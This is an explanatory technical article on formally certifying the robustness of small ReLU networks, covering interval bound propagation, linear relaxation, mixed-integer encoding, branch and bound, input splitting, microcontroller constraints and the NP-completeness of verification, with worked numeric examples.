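# Formal Robustness Certification for Compact Neural Networks and the Trade-off between Size and Accuracy

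## What a robustness certificate says and what makes a network compact

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a neural network's input, up to a stated size, alters the network's output. A few researchers worked on such proofs earlier, but interest grew quickly after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that accurate image classifiers assign wrong classes to images after changes too slight for a person to notice. The proofs require far more computation than running the network, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so researchers can complete them most often for small networks.

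Engineers want small networks because the microcontrollers in sensors, wearables and cars have little memory and power, as do many flight computers. This need only partly coincides with the need for networks that can be certified. A network can take up few bytes and still be hard to verify, and the steps that shrink it can lower its accuracy, its robustness or both. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) reports that most methods for training certifiable networks assume full-precision weights and most compression methods ignore certification, so people who need both have had to give up one.

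### The robustness property

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a simple non-linear function to every result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer omits the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

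An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the network gets wrong although it gets the original right. Local robustness at an input x is the absence of any change of class nearby:

for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, the predicted class is unchanged.

Here ε is the perturbation radius, and the bars denote the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the size of a change by the largest change to any single input value. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, a radius of 2/255 lets each of the 3,072 values move up or down by up to two brightness levels. Counting whole levels only, that allows 5^3,072 images, a number with 2,148 digits, which is too many to check one at a time.

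A proof works with the margin instead, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin stays above zero everywhere in the region, the class cannot change. A tiny network, close to one that Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use as their running example, shows the whole argument. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and two classes, A and B:

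- u₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and u₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1)
- v₁ = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1) and v₂ = max(0, u₁ − u₂ − 1)
- score A = v₁ − v₂ + 1 and score B = v₂ − 0.5

At the input (0, 0), all four units output zero, the scores are 1 and −0.5, and the network predicts A with a margin of 1.5. At any input, A's lead over B is 1.5 + v₁ − 2v₂. Since u₂ is never negative, v₁ is at least v₂, so the lead is at least 1.5 − v₂. If each input moves by up to 1, u₁ is at most 2 and v₂ is at most 1, so the lead is at least 0.5, which completes the certificate for ε = 1. The same steps give a lead of at least 2.5 − 2ε for any radius ε from 0.5 upwards. The corner (ε, ε) attains that bound, so the network is robust only up to a radius of 1.25.

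### What a certificate adds to an attack or a sample

Most researchers test robustness by attacking the network. The usual method, projected gradient descent, moves the input step by step in the direction that raises the network's error, while keeping it within the radius. A successful attack disproves robustness by producing a counterexample, but a counterexample may still exist if the attack fails.

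The tiny network shows how little it takes. At ε = 1.3 it is not robust, since B wins wherever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2.5. But that region is a small triangle in one corner, about one part in 1,350 of the permitted square, and a hundred random points would miss it 93 times out of 100. A gradient attack that starts from (0, 0) does no better. Both units of the second hidden layer are off there, the gradient is exactly zero, and the attack never moves. (Restarts from random points would find the corner soon enough. In a network with thousands of inputs nobody knows how many restarts are enough.)

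Random sampling supports a weaker kind of guarantee. If 10,000 points drawn at random from the region all keep their class, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of the region's points change class. That may be enough for random sensor noise, but it gives little assurance against an attacker who searches for the points that change class.

A certificate also does not show that the prediction is correct. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) explains that a programmer can define the factorial function and prove that a program computes it, but nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Researchers therefore verify robustness, which can be proved without such a definition but is a rather weak property. A network that answers "frog" to every image is robust at every input and every radius. The choice of ε also matters. As Meng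 and colleagues point out, a negligible radius makes the result uninformative, and too large a radius includes inputs that should get a different class.

### Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and the verifier

Researchers therefore report two figures together. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. A verifier is a program that searches for proofs of robustness, and certified accuracy is the share of those inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at radius ε. The always-frog network scores about 10% on both if the test set has ten equally common classes.

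Two properties of the verifier affect the second figure. A sound verifier never calls a non-robust input robust. A complete verifier, given enough time, always decides, either with a proof or with a counterexample. An incomplete one may stop without an answer. Suppose a test set has ten inputs:

| Test input | Correct class? | Robust in fact? | Attack | Sound, incomplete verifier | Sound, complete verifier |
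|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | yes | yes | finds nothing | proof | proof |
| 6–7 | yes | yes | finds nothing | no answer | proof |
| 8 | yes | no | finds nothing | no answer | counterexample |
| 9 | yes | no | counterexample | no answer | counterexample |
| 10 | no | yes, in the wrong class | not run | not run | not run |

Clean accuracy is 90%. The network classifies 80% of the inputs correctly under attack, but this overstates its robustness because the attack misses an adversarial example for input 8. For the same network, certified accuracy is 50% with the incomplete verifier and 70% with the complete one. If the complete verifier ran out of time on input 7, its figure would drop to 60%. An unsound verifier might wrongly certify input 8 and report 80%, which would guarantee nothing. Input 10 never counts because the network misclassifies it, even though a verifier could prove that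 the wrong class is stable.

Gaps of the same kind appear on real networks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) retrained a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it at ε = 2/255. Clean accuracy was 80.0%. The network withstood an attack on 68.8% of the test images, and a fast incomplete verifier proved it robust on 50.1%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. For the original version of the classifier, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma and colleagues, 2023), an incomplete verifier gave a certified accuracy of 51.4%, and a complete one, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image, gave 63.2%, a gain of about 12 points from changing only the verifier. The same change added less than one point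 for their network at ε = 8/255. A certified accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the verifier and the time limit.

Each certificate is a proof about one input, while certified accuracy is a statistic that estimates how often a proof will exist for new inputs that resemble the test set. Each proof is also sound only under a particular model of arithmetic. Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact reals, but computers round them, and Meng and colleagues found that only three of the 39 works they surveyed deal with this.

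### Several sizes for one network

"Small" can refer to at least six quantities:

- the number of parameters (weights and biases)
- the number of bits per weight
- the bytes that the parameters occupy, which follow from the parameter count and the bits
- the number of neurons
- the number of unstable neurons, meaning ReLU units whose input can take either sign within the perturbation region
- the input dimension, the number of values the network reads

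Hardware limits how many bytes a network can use and how many operations it can run. On a microcontroller, the weights usually sit in permanent flash storage and the intermediate values in a smaller working memory, SRAM. Both are on the same chip, so a designer cannot add more memory later. The number of multiplications and additions determines the delay and energy per prediction.

The computation needed for a proof depends on the number of unstable neurons, which are the ReLUs that can switch between on and off within the region being verified. Each ReLU has these two cases, so an exact encoding of a network with n ReLUs contains up to 2ⁿ combinations. That is 16 for the tiny network above and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for one with 300 ReLUs. Verifiers avoid nearly all of these combinations because a ReLU that cannot switch within the region needs no case split. The number of unstable neurons depends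 on the input and ε as well as the network, so it cannot be determined from file size.

Each network in a much-studied family for aircraft collision avoidance, for example, has 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and 5 outputs. The first layer has 5 × 50 = 250 weights, each of the five connections between hidden layers has 50 × 50 = 2,500, and the last layer has 50 × 5 = 250, for a total of 13,000. Adding 305 biases gives 13,305 parameters. They take up about 53 KB as 32-bit floating-point numbers, at four bytes each, or about 13 KB as 8-bit integers.

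The obvious comparison is CNN-7, a seven-layer image classifier that Kaulen and colleagues call the de facto standard for evaluating certified training. Its first five layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image and reuse the same few weights at every position. The layers that De Palma and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 add up to about 17.2 million parameters.

| | 5 inputs, 6 × 50 hidden units, 5 outputs | CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 |
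|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | 5 | 3,072 |
| Parameters | 13,305 | about 17.2 million |
| ReLU units | 300 | about 230,000 |
| Multiply-add operations per prediction | 13,000 | about 151 million |
| Size at 32 bits per parameter | 53 KB | 69 MB |
| Size at 8 bits | 13 KB | 17 MB |
| Size at 1 bit | 1.7 KB | 2.1 MB |

CNN-7 also shows that parameter count and ReLU count can reflect very different parts of a network. A single fully connected layer holds nearly 98% of its parameters but only 512 of its 230,000 ReLUs. Deleting nine tenths of that layer's weights would shrink the file by almost nine tenths and might not remove any ReLUs.

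*Efficient Neural Networks for Tiny Machine Learning* (Lê, Wolinski and Arbel, 2023) lists the memory of some typical microcontrollers. A five-dollar chip with an Arm Cortex-M7 processor has 384 KB of SRAM and 2,048 KB of flash. A three-dollar Cortex-M4 has 160 KB and 512 KB. A one-dollar Cortex-M0+ has 8 KB of SRAM, 16 KB of flash and no support for floating-point arithmetic. The 13,305-parameter network fits on the M7 and the M4 even in 32-bit floats. On the M0+ it fits only as 8-bit integers, which leaves about 3 KB for the program. CNN-7 fits on none of them, since even in 8-bit form it needs about eight times the flash of the M7. If its weights did fit, a single prediction would still take around 0.7 seconds at the 432 million floating-point operations per second that the paper gives for the M7.

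Papers on certification and papers on embedded machine learning use "small" differently. For Lê and colleagues, a microcontroller model has fewer than a million parameters and takes up less than 1 MB, a mobile model has about a million parameters, and anything above ten million belongs in the cloud. By that scale CNN-7, the usual test network in certified training, is a cloud model. Verification researchers tend to think of it as modest, and by the standards of image recognition it is. A result about "small" networks in a certification paper may therefore concern a network a thousand times too big for the device an embedded engineer has in mind.

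Pruning, one of three compression methods common in this subject, removes parts of a network. Unstructured pruning removes single weights. It leaves the neurons in place and saves memory only if the software stores the resulting zeros compactly. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters, so it also reduces the neuron count.

Quantization stores weights, and often intermediate values, in fewer bits. In the simplest scheme that Lê and colleagues describe, a program multiplies each number by a power of two and rounds down to an integer. With a factor of 128, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47, which represents about 0.367. The quantized network therefore computes a slightly different function from the original.

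Binarization is the extreme case, in which weights, and often activations, take only the values −1 and +1. Xu and Singh note that this greatly reduces memory and computation but also reduces accuracy somewhat. Even at one bit per parameter, CNN-7 would take about 2.1 MB, slightly too much for the flash of the Cortex-M7.

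## How robustness is proved for a small ReLU network

The proof for the tiny network above took only a few lines because its weights were convenient, but a verifier must work for any weights. Albarghouthi divides verification methods into two families. Constraint-based methods encode the network and the property as a system of constraints and solve it, which makes them complete. Abstraction-based methods enclose a set of inputs in a simple shape, such as a box, and pass the whole set through the network at once. They are faster but incomplete. Most current verifiers combine the two approaches.

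A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the main methods:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)
- margin = c − h₁ − h₂

For the input (0, 0) and ε = 1, x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1]. The constant c is the margin at the unperturbed input. The maximum of h₁ + h₂ over this region is 2, reached for instance at (1, 0), so the network is robust exactly when c is above 2. A method that overestimates h₁ + h₂ needs a larger c to complete a proof, so the smallest sufficient c measures the method's precision.

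### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper bound for every value through the network, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

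where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A negative weight flips an interval but does not make it any narrower, which is why the signs drop out of the radius. The new bounds are l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′. Since a ReLU never decreases when its input grows, applying it to both ends gives the interval [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The centres of z₁ and z₂ are therefore 0 and their radii are 1 + 1 = 2, so both lie in [−2, 2]. Then h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2], their sum is at most 4, and the margin is at least c − 4. IBP proves robustness only if c > 4, although the network is robust whenever c > 2.

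IBP loses precision here because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could peak together. h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1), but IBP keeps one interval per neuron and doesn't track how the neurons depend on the same inputs. The same problem affects the tiny network of the previous section. At ε = 1 its lead never falls below 0.5, yet IBP can only guarantee a lead of at least −0.5. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives another small case, in which the losing class always trails by at least 0.3 but the IBP bound allows it to lead by 0.6.

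IBP trades precision for speed and takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. Gowal and colleagues recover some precision at the last layer by bounding the margin directly instead of bounding each score. Suppose score A is h + 1 and score B is h, with h in [0, 2]. Separate bounds give A ≥ 1 and B ≤ 2, so they guarantee only a margin of at least −1. Subtracting first cancels h and gives the correct margin, 1. With ten classes, the proof needs all nine margins, one for each rival class, to be positive.

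### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the dependence on the inputs. It replaces each ReLU by a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound, both written in terms of the ReLU's own input z. A well-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced for ReLUs and several smoother functions. The lines depend on the bounds l ≤ z ≤ u:

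- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is stable and always on, and ReLU(z) = z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable and always off, and ReLU(z) = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Both neurons in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. It matches the ReLU at both ends and is too high by 1 at z = 0.

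The verifier then works backwards from the margin. Where a neuron has a positive coefficient it inserts the lower line, and where the coefficient is negative it inserts the upper line. Here both coefficients are −1:

margin ≥ c − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1)

= c − 2 − (z₁ + z₂)/2

= c − 2 − x₁

≥ c − 3.

In the third line x₂ cancels, which cannot happen with intervals. The proof now works whenever c > 3. The last step is easy for any number of inputs, because the minimum of a linear function a·x + d over a box with centre x₀ and radius ε is a·x₀ + d − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

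In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution through every layer until only the inputs remain. DeepPoly, one of the most widely used certifiers of this type according to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), works this way. It attaches two numbers and two linear expressions to each neuron, and the sign of each weight determines which expression it substitutes going backwards. Each hidden neuron's bounds l and u also require a separate back-substitution. Zhang and colleagues put the total computation at O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons, which is more than IBP requires but still polynomial.

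The slope α of the lower line can be chosen. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. This rule is sensible for a single neuron, but in a network it can make the linear relaxation looser than IBP. Suppose the margin were c + h₁ + h₂. Its true minimum is c, and IBP gives exactly that because it bounds each h below by zero. The area rule sets α = 1 for both neurons, which gives the lower bound c + z₁ + z₂ = c + 2x₁, whose minimum is c − 2. With α = 0 for both, the bound would have been c.

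Later verifiers tune the slopes α by gradient ascent, a method called α-CROWN. The tuning can stop at any time because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

Tuning does not improve the bound on the original margin, c − h₁ − h₂, because that bound uses only the upper lines. A slower method, which gives all the linear bounds (h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line) to a linear-programming solver at once, does not improve it either. The solver also returns c − 3, at the point x = (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, although the real network has h₁ = h₂ = 1 there. Any method that relaxes each ReLU separately has this limit. A tighter bound requires either adding constraints that involve several neurons jointly or splitting the problem into cases.

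### Mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode each unstable ReLU exactly by adding one variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

With a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, so h = z because h ≥ z also holds. With a = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. In each case, the other upper bound on h adds no restriction. Stable neurons need no extra variable because they are already linear.

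In the example, the solver minimises c − h₁ − h₂ subject to hᵢ ≤ 2aᵢ, hᵢ ≤ zᵢ + 2(1 − aᵢ), the two lower bounds on each h and the box constraints on x₁ and x₂. The optimum is c − 2, so the proof succeeds whenever c > 2. For a smaller c, the solver returns a minimising input, such as (1, 0), as a counterexample.

A solver normally begins by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. Tjeng and colleagues note that this turns the encoding back into the linear relaxation. In the example, the solver starts from c − 3, with both a's at 0.75. It then restricts the a's to whole numbers, raising the bound as it goes. How much the bound must rise depends on l and u. With the loose values −100 and 100, the encoding would still be exact, but the starting bound would be c − 101.

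Good bounds also take time to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programming only for neurons whose sign the intervals don't determine. In the first layer, interval bounds are already as tight as possible because the inputs vary independently of one another.

### Branch and bound

A mixed-integer solver explores the on/off cases by branch and bound, and a verifier can also run that search itself. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, set out a general scheme and show that earlier verifiers built on logic solvers, such as Reluplex and Planet, are special cases of it. Applied to robustness, it runs as follows:

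1. Choose an open problem and split it into smaller ones.
2. For each part, compute a lower bound on the margin from a relaxation.
3. If the lower bound is above zero, that part is proved.
4. Otherwise run the network on a concrete input from that part. A negative margin is a counterexample and ends the search.
5. Keep the parts that remain undecided and repeat until there are none.

When c = 2.1, the linear relaxation of the whole problem gives a lower bound of −0.9 on the margin. Because this bound is negative, it does not prove robustness. The relaxation's worst point, (1, 0), is not a counterexample, since the network's actual margin there is 0.1. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases according to the sign of z₁.

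If z₁ < 0, then h₁ = 0. The upper line for h₂ gives at most 2, so the margin is at least c − 2 = 0.1 and this case is proved. If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = z₁, and the margin is at least c − 1 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. This bound can be as low as −0.9, so it does not prove the case. Splitting the case on the sign of z₂ removes the last relaxation. The margin is then c − 2x₁ when z₂ ≥ 0 and c − x₁ − x₂ when z₂ < 0. Both are at least 0.1, so this case is also proved.

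That makes three final cases. Splitting both neurons from the outset would give four, in each of which h₁ + h₂ is a plain linear function:

| h₁ + h₂ | z₂ ≥ 0 | z₂ < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 2x₁, at most 2 | x₁ + x₂, at most 2 |
| z₁ < 0 | x₁ − x₂, at most 2 | 0 |

Together, the four cases prove robustness for every c > 2, and this bound is exact. Early stopping saves only one case out of four here, but it makes the search possible on a network with dozens of unstable neurons.

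The order of the splits also matters. In a single backward pass, Bunel and colleagues estimate how much splitting each available neuron would raise the bound, then split the one with the highest estimate. A later strategy, filtered smart branching, takes the best few candidates and computes the bounds that would result from splitting each one before choosing.

In this search, plain CROWN can set h₁ to zero when z₁ < 0, but it cannot use that inequality to narrow the range of inputs. When both neurons are off, z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ is negative, so x₁ is too. CROWN still allows x₁ to reach 1 because it uses only the original box. If a later neuron depended on x₁, its bound would be looser than necessary.

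Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this with one extra multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. Because z₁ and z₂ are both negative in this case,

x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂,

and choosing β₁ = β₂ = ½ makes the right-hand side zero. Any non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune the β's by gradient ascent along with the α's. If the bounds l and u are held fixed, the best α and β give exactly the same result as a linear-programming solver. Tuning the hidden neurons' bounds as well can do better than that.

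The multipliers are also necessary for completeness. With them, β-CROWN's bound for each case is exact once the search has split every unstable neuron, because each case is then linear. If time runs out before then, the lowest bound among the cases explored so far is still sound for the whole region, so a complete verifier also works as a strong incomplete one.

### The same network with stable neurons

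If the weights stay the same and the box moves to centre (1, 0) with radius 0.4, then x₁ lies in [0.6, 1.4] and x₂ in [−0.4, 0.4]. Both z₁ and z₂ have centre 1 and radius 0.8, so they lie in [0.2, 1.8]. Neither can become negative, so both neurons are stable.

With both ReLUs always on, h₁ + h₂ = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2.8. Linear relaxation finds this maximum exactly because no ReLU needs relaxing. The mixed-integer program needs no binary variables, and branch and bound finishes without splitting. All three methods prove robustness whenever c > 2.8.

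IBP still adds the two upper bounds and gets 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6. It has lost 0.8 on a network that behaves, inside this box, like a single linear function. Mao and colleagues explain this with a formula for networks that have no active non-linearity. The exact output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε, taking absolute values before the opposite signs can cancel. In the example W₂ = (1, 1) and W₂W₁ = (2, 0), which gives a radius of 0.8, but |W₂||W₁| = (2, 2) gives 1.6. (The ratio of the two, 0.5, is what Mao and colleagues call tightness.)

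IBP is loose because it ignores shared dependence between neurons, even when they are all stable, and because it handles unstable neurons poorly. Linear relaxation loses precision only at unstable neurons.

Both neurons in this example stay stable up to a radius of 0.5. Beyond that, they become unstable, and an exact proof may again need to consider separate cases.

Verifiers sometimes check a case that contains no inputs, because loose bounds made a stable neuron look unstable or because two splits contradict each other. In the moved box, z₁ < 0 would be such a case, since z₁ is at least 0.2 there. Adding βz₁ to the margin raises its lower bound by at least 0.2β, so the bound grows without limit as β grows, which shows that the case is empty. According to Wang and colleagues, CROWN without the multipliers cannot detect such cases, and branch and bound built on it is incomplete unless a slower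 solver checks for them.

### Why exact proofs suit small networks

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases to check. A small network has fewer neurons that could be unstable, and each case also takes less computation. Bunel and colleagues report 0.17 seconds per linear program on an image classifier with 1,226 ReLUs and more than 2 seconds on one with 4,804. At those speeds, a solver can finish about 21,000 linear programs in an hour on the smaller classifier but fewer than 1,800 on the larger.

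On small networks, a verifier can also compute better bounds before it starts splitting. Finding the best l and u for a neuron takes two linear programs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. That is 600 programs for the 300-ReLU collision-avoidance networks and about 460,000 for CNN-7. Bunel and colleagues recompute these bounds in every case on small networks and find that the gain is often significant. They consider this infeasible on networks with large convolutional layers, so there they accept rougher bounds and explore more cases. Wang and colleagues go further on digit classifiers with a few hundred to 1,600 hidden neurons, spending 80% of the time budget computing some of the hidden neurons' bounds by mixed-integer programming before starting branch and bound.

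Exact proofs are sometimes feasible on much larger networks too. Tjeng and colleagues verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. This was feasible because a large fraction of those ReLUs were stable within the perturbation region. On a 4,804-ReLU digit classifier trained for robustness, at ε = 0.1, the median number of search nodes was zero, so at least half the images needed no search. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of the perturbation region, the average number of nodes rose from about 2 to about 650. An ordinary network of the same size, with many more unstable ReLUs, may be infeasible to verify exactly.

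### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons. It cuts the range of one input in half, bounds the network's output over each smaller box, and cuts again any box where the bound fails to prove robustness. Smaller boxes leave fewer neurons unstable and tighten the linear bounds on those that remain unstable.

In the example with inputs in [−1, 1], halving both input ranges lowers the linear bound on h₁ + h₂ from 3 to 2.5. A second round lowers it to 2.25, and after k rounds the bound is 2 + 2⁻ᵏ. The bound never reaches the exact value of 2, because a box at the corner (1, 1) always contains inputs on both sides of z₂ = 0. For c = 2.1, four rounds are enough. If the verifier quarters only the boxes that fail, it ends up with 22 boxes, compared with three cases when it splits the neurons.

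Splitting inputs can work about as well as splitting neurons when a network has few inputs and many neurons. The collision-avoidance networks have 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, and halving the range of one input narrows the ranges of neurons throughout the network. Input splits also never produce a case that contains no inputs. Splitting a neuron fixes whether that neuron is active and helps tighten the bounds in later layers, but Bunel and colleagues point out that it may not improve the bounds in earlier layers. On these networks, they found little difference between a simple input-splitting method and a simple neuron-splitting one. They found a clear gain from choosing which input to split by its estimated effect on the bound instead of always splitting the input with the widest range.

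Input splitting is impractical for images because it can create too many boxes. Halving the range of each of 5 inputs once makes 32 boxes, while doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image makes 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits. A verifier need not split every input, but splitting one pixel's range usually changes little. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses only neuron splits because they are far more efficient when there are many inputs. Input splitting remains a viable option for the low-dimensional sensor data that many embedded networks process.

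### Time, memory and precision

The methods differ in memory as well as time. IBP stores two numbers per neuron. Back-substitution needs a coefficient for each pair of neurons in the two layers it connects, or 2,500 coefficients for two layers of 50 neurons. The first two layers of CNN-7 have 65,536 neurons each, so a full table of coefficients between them would have 4.3 billion entries and take 17 GB at four bytes per entry. Most of those entries would be zero, because the filters are local.

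| Method | Time | Memory | Precision | Proves the first box if | Proves the moved box if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | about two predictions | two numbers per neuron | usually the loosest | c > 4 | c > 3.6 |
| Linear relaxation | polynomial | coefficients between pairs of layers | exact if all neurons are stable | c > 3 | c > 2.8 |
| Mixed-integer program | exponential in the unstable neurons at worst | the linear program and the search tree | exact | c > 2 | c > 2.8 |
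| Branch and bound on neurons | exponential in the unstable neurons at worst | bounds for every open case | exact once all are split | c > 2 | c > 2.8 |
| Branch and bound on inputs | exponential in the inputs at worst | bounds for every open box | approaches exact | c > 2 | c > 2.8 |

### How current verifiers combine the methods

Verifiers usually start with methods that need little compute. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes the developers' descriptions of 13 verifiers. The simplest, SuperSimple, runs a projected gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three are inconclusive. Complete verifiers continue the analysis in such cases.

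α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, uses linear bound propagation as its core. It runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and tunes the α's for the hidden neurons and the margin together. For a network that this does not settle, it starts branch and bound, and includes the split conditions through the β multipliers. Bound propagation consists largely of matrix multiplications, so the GPU can process many cases at once. Linear-programming solvers are hard to parallelise in this way, which is the main reason why α,β-CROWN avoids them on large networks.

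It also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real output of the network satisfies but some relaxed points violate. In the two-neuron example, h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 is a cutting plane. It excludes the false point h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, and adding it would prove robustness for every c > 2 without any splits. Useful cutting planes are much harder to find in a real network.

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can use a mixed-integer solver instead. It first computes tight bounds l and u for the hidden neurons with α-CROWN, so the encoding needs binary variables only for neurons that still appear unstable. A general solver is thorough but slow on each case, so this approach suits small networks, which have few cases.

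Other tools use variants of this method. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs for smaller networks and problems, and splits the neurons for larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both inputs and neurons at the same time. It encloses the reachable values in zonotopes, which are boxes with slanted sides. Like linear relaxations, zonotopes preserve some of the dependence between neurons.

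## What determines the cost of verification

The time for a branch-and-bound proof is roughly the number of cases the verifier has to bound, multiplied by the time per case. A small network limits both, but within that limit the number of cases depends on characteristics that can't be inferred from file size. In the 2026 verification competition, one tool proved 15 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters but none of the properties of a controller with 275 parameters.

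### The worst case

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and the problem is at least as hard as any other whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

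Robustness verification is a reachability problem. Given constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, the verifier must determine whether any permitted input produces a permitted output. For robustness, the input constraint is the perturbation box, and the output constraint is that a rival class scores at least as high as the predicted one. A solution is therefore a counterexample, and a certificate proves that none exists. Counterexamples are always quick to check, but a proof of robustness may have to cover exponentially many cases.

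Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues. The first half has to show that a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the solution but did not limit how many digits its real-valued coordinates might need. Sälzer and Lange use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs instead. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU is linear, and a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists.

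This repair is useful for small networks because bounding the number of ReLUs also bounds the number of patterns. The whole problem then takes polynomial time, regardless of how many weights or inputs the network has.

The second half of the proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test this clause:

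max(0, 1 − A − (1 − B) − C) = max(0, B − A − C).

It outputs 1 if the clause fails (A = 0, B = 1, C = 0) and 0 otherwise. The difficulty is that a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added a small sub-network to exclude them, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it lets through every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes

z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

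which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 0.3, for example, it gives −0.3.

They then showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if each constraint involves only one input or output. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves hardness for networks that use only ReLUs and extends the first half of the proof to every piecewise linear activation function.

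The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026, Anthropic refuted it in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and OpenAI refuted it with a machine-checked proof that Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Lower bounds on verification time that assumed the hypothesis no longer follow, but NP-completeness still holds because it does not depend on the hypothesis.

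Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester has turned this translation into a benchmark called SAT ReLU. It has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas, with v between 2 and 100 variables and c between v and 5v clauses. Each formula becomes a network with v inputs and one hidden layer of c + 2v units, with one ReLU per clause and two per variable, as in the construction above. The limits on v and c allow at most 700 hidden units. Ladner and colleagues report that the largest network has about 35,000 parameters, or 35 KB in 8-bit form, so it would fit easily in the flash of the three-dollar Cortex-M4.

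### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026, the seventh annual competition for neural network verifiers, shows how much these worst cases matter in practice. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits within each benchmark were supposed to total at most six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing, and an incorrect answer lost 150. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100.

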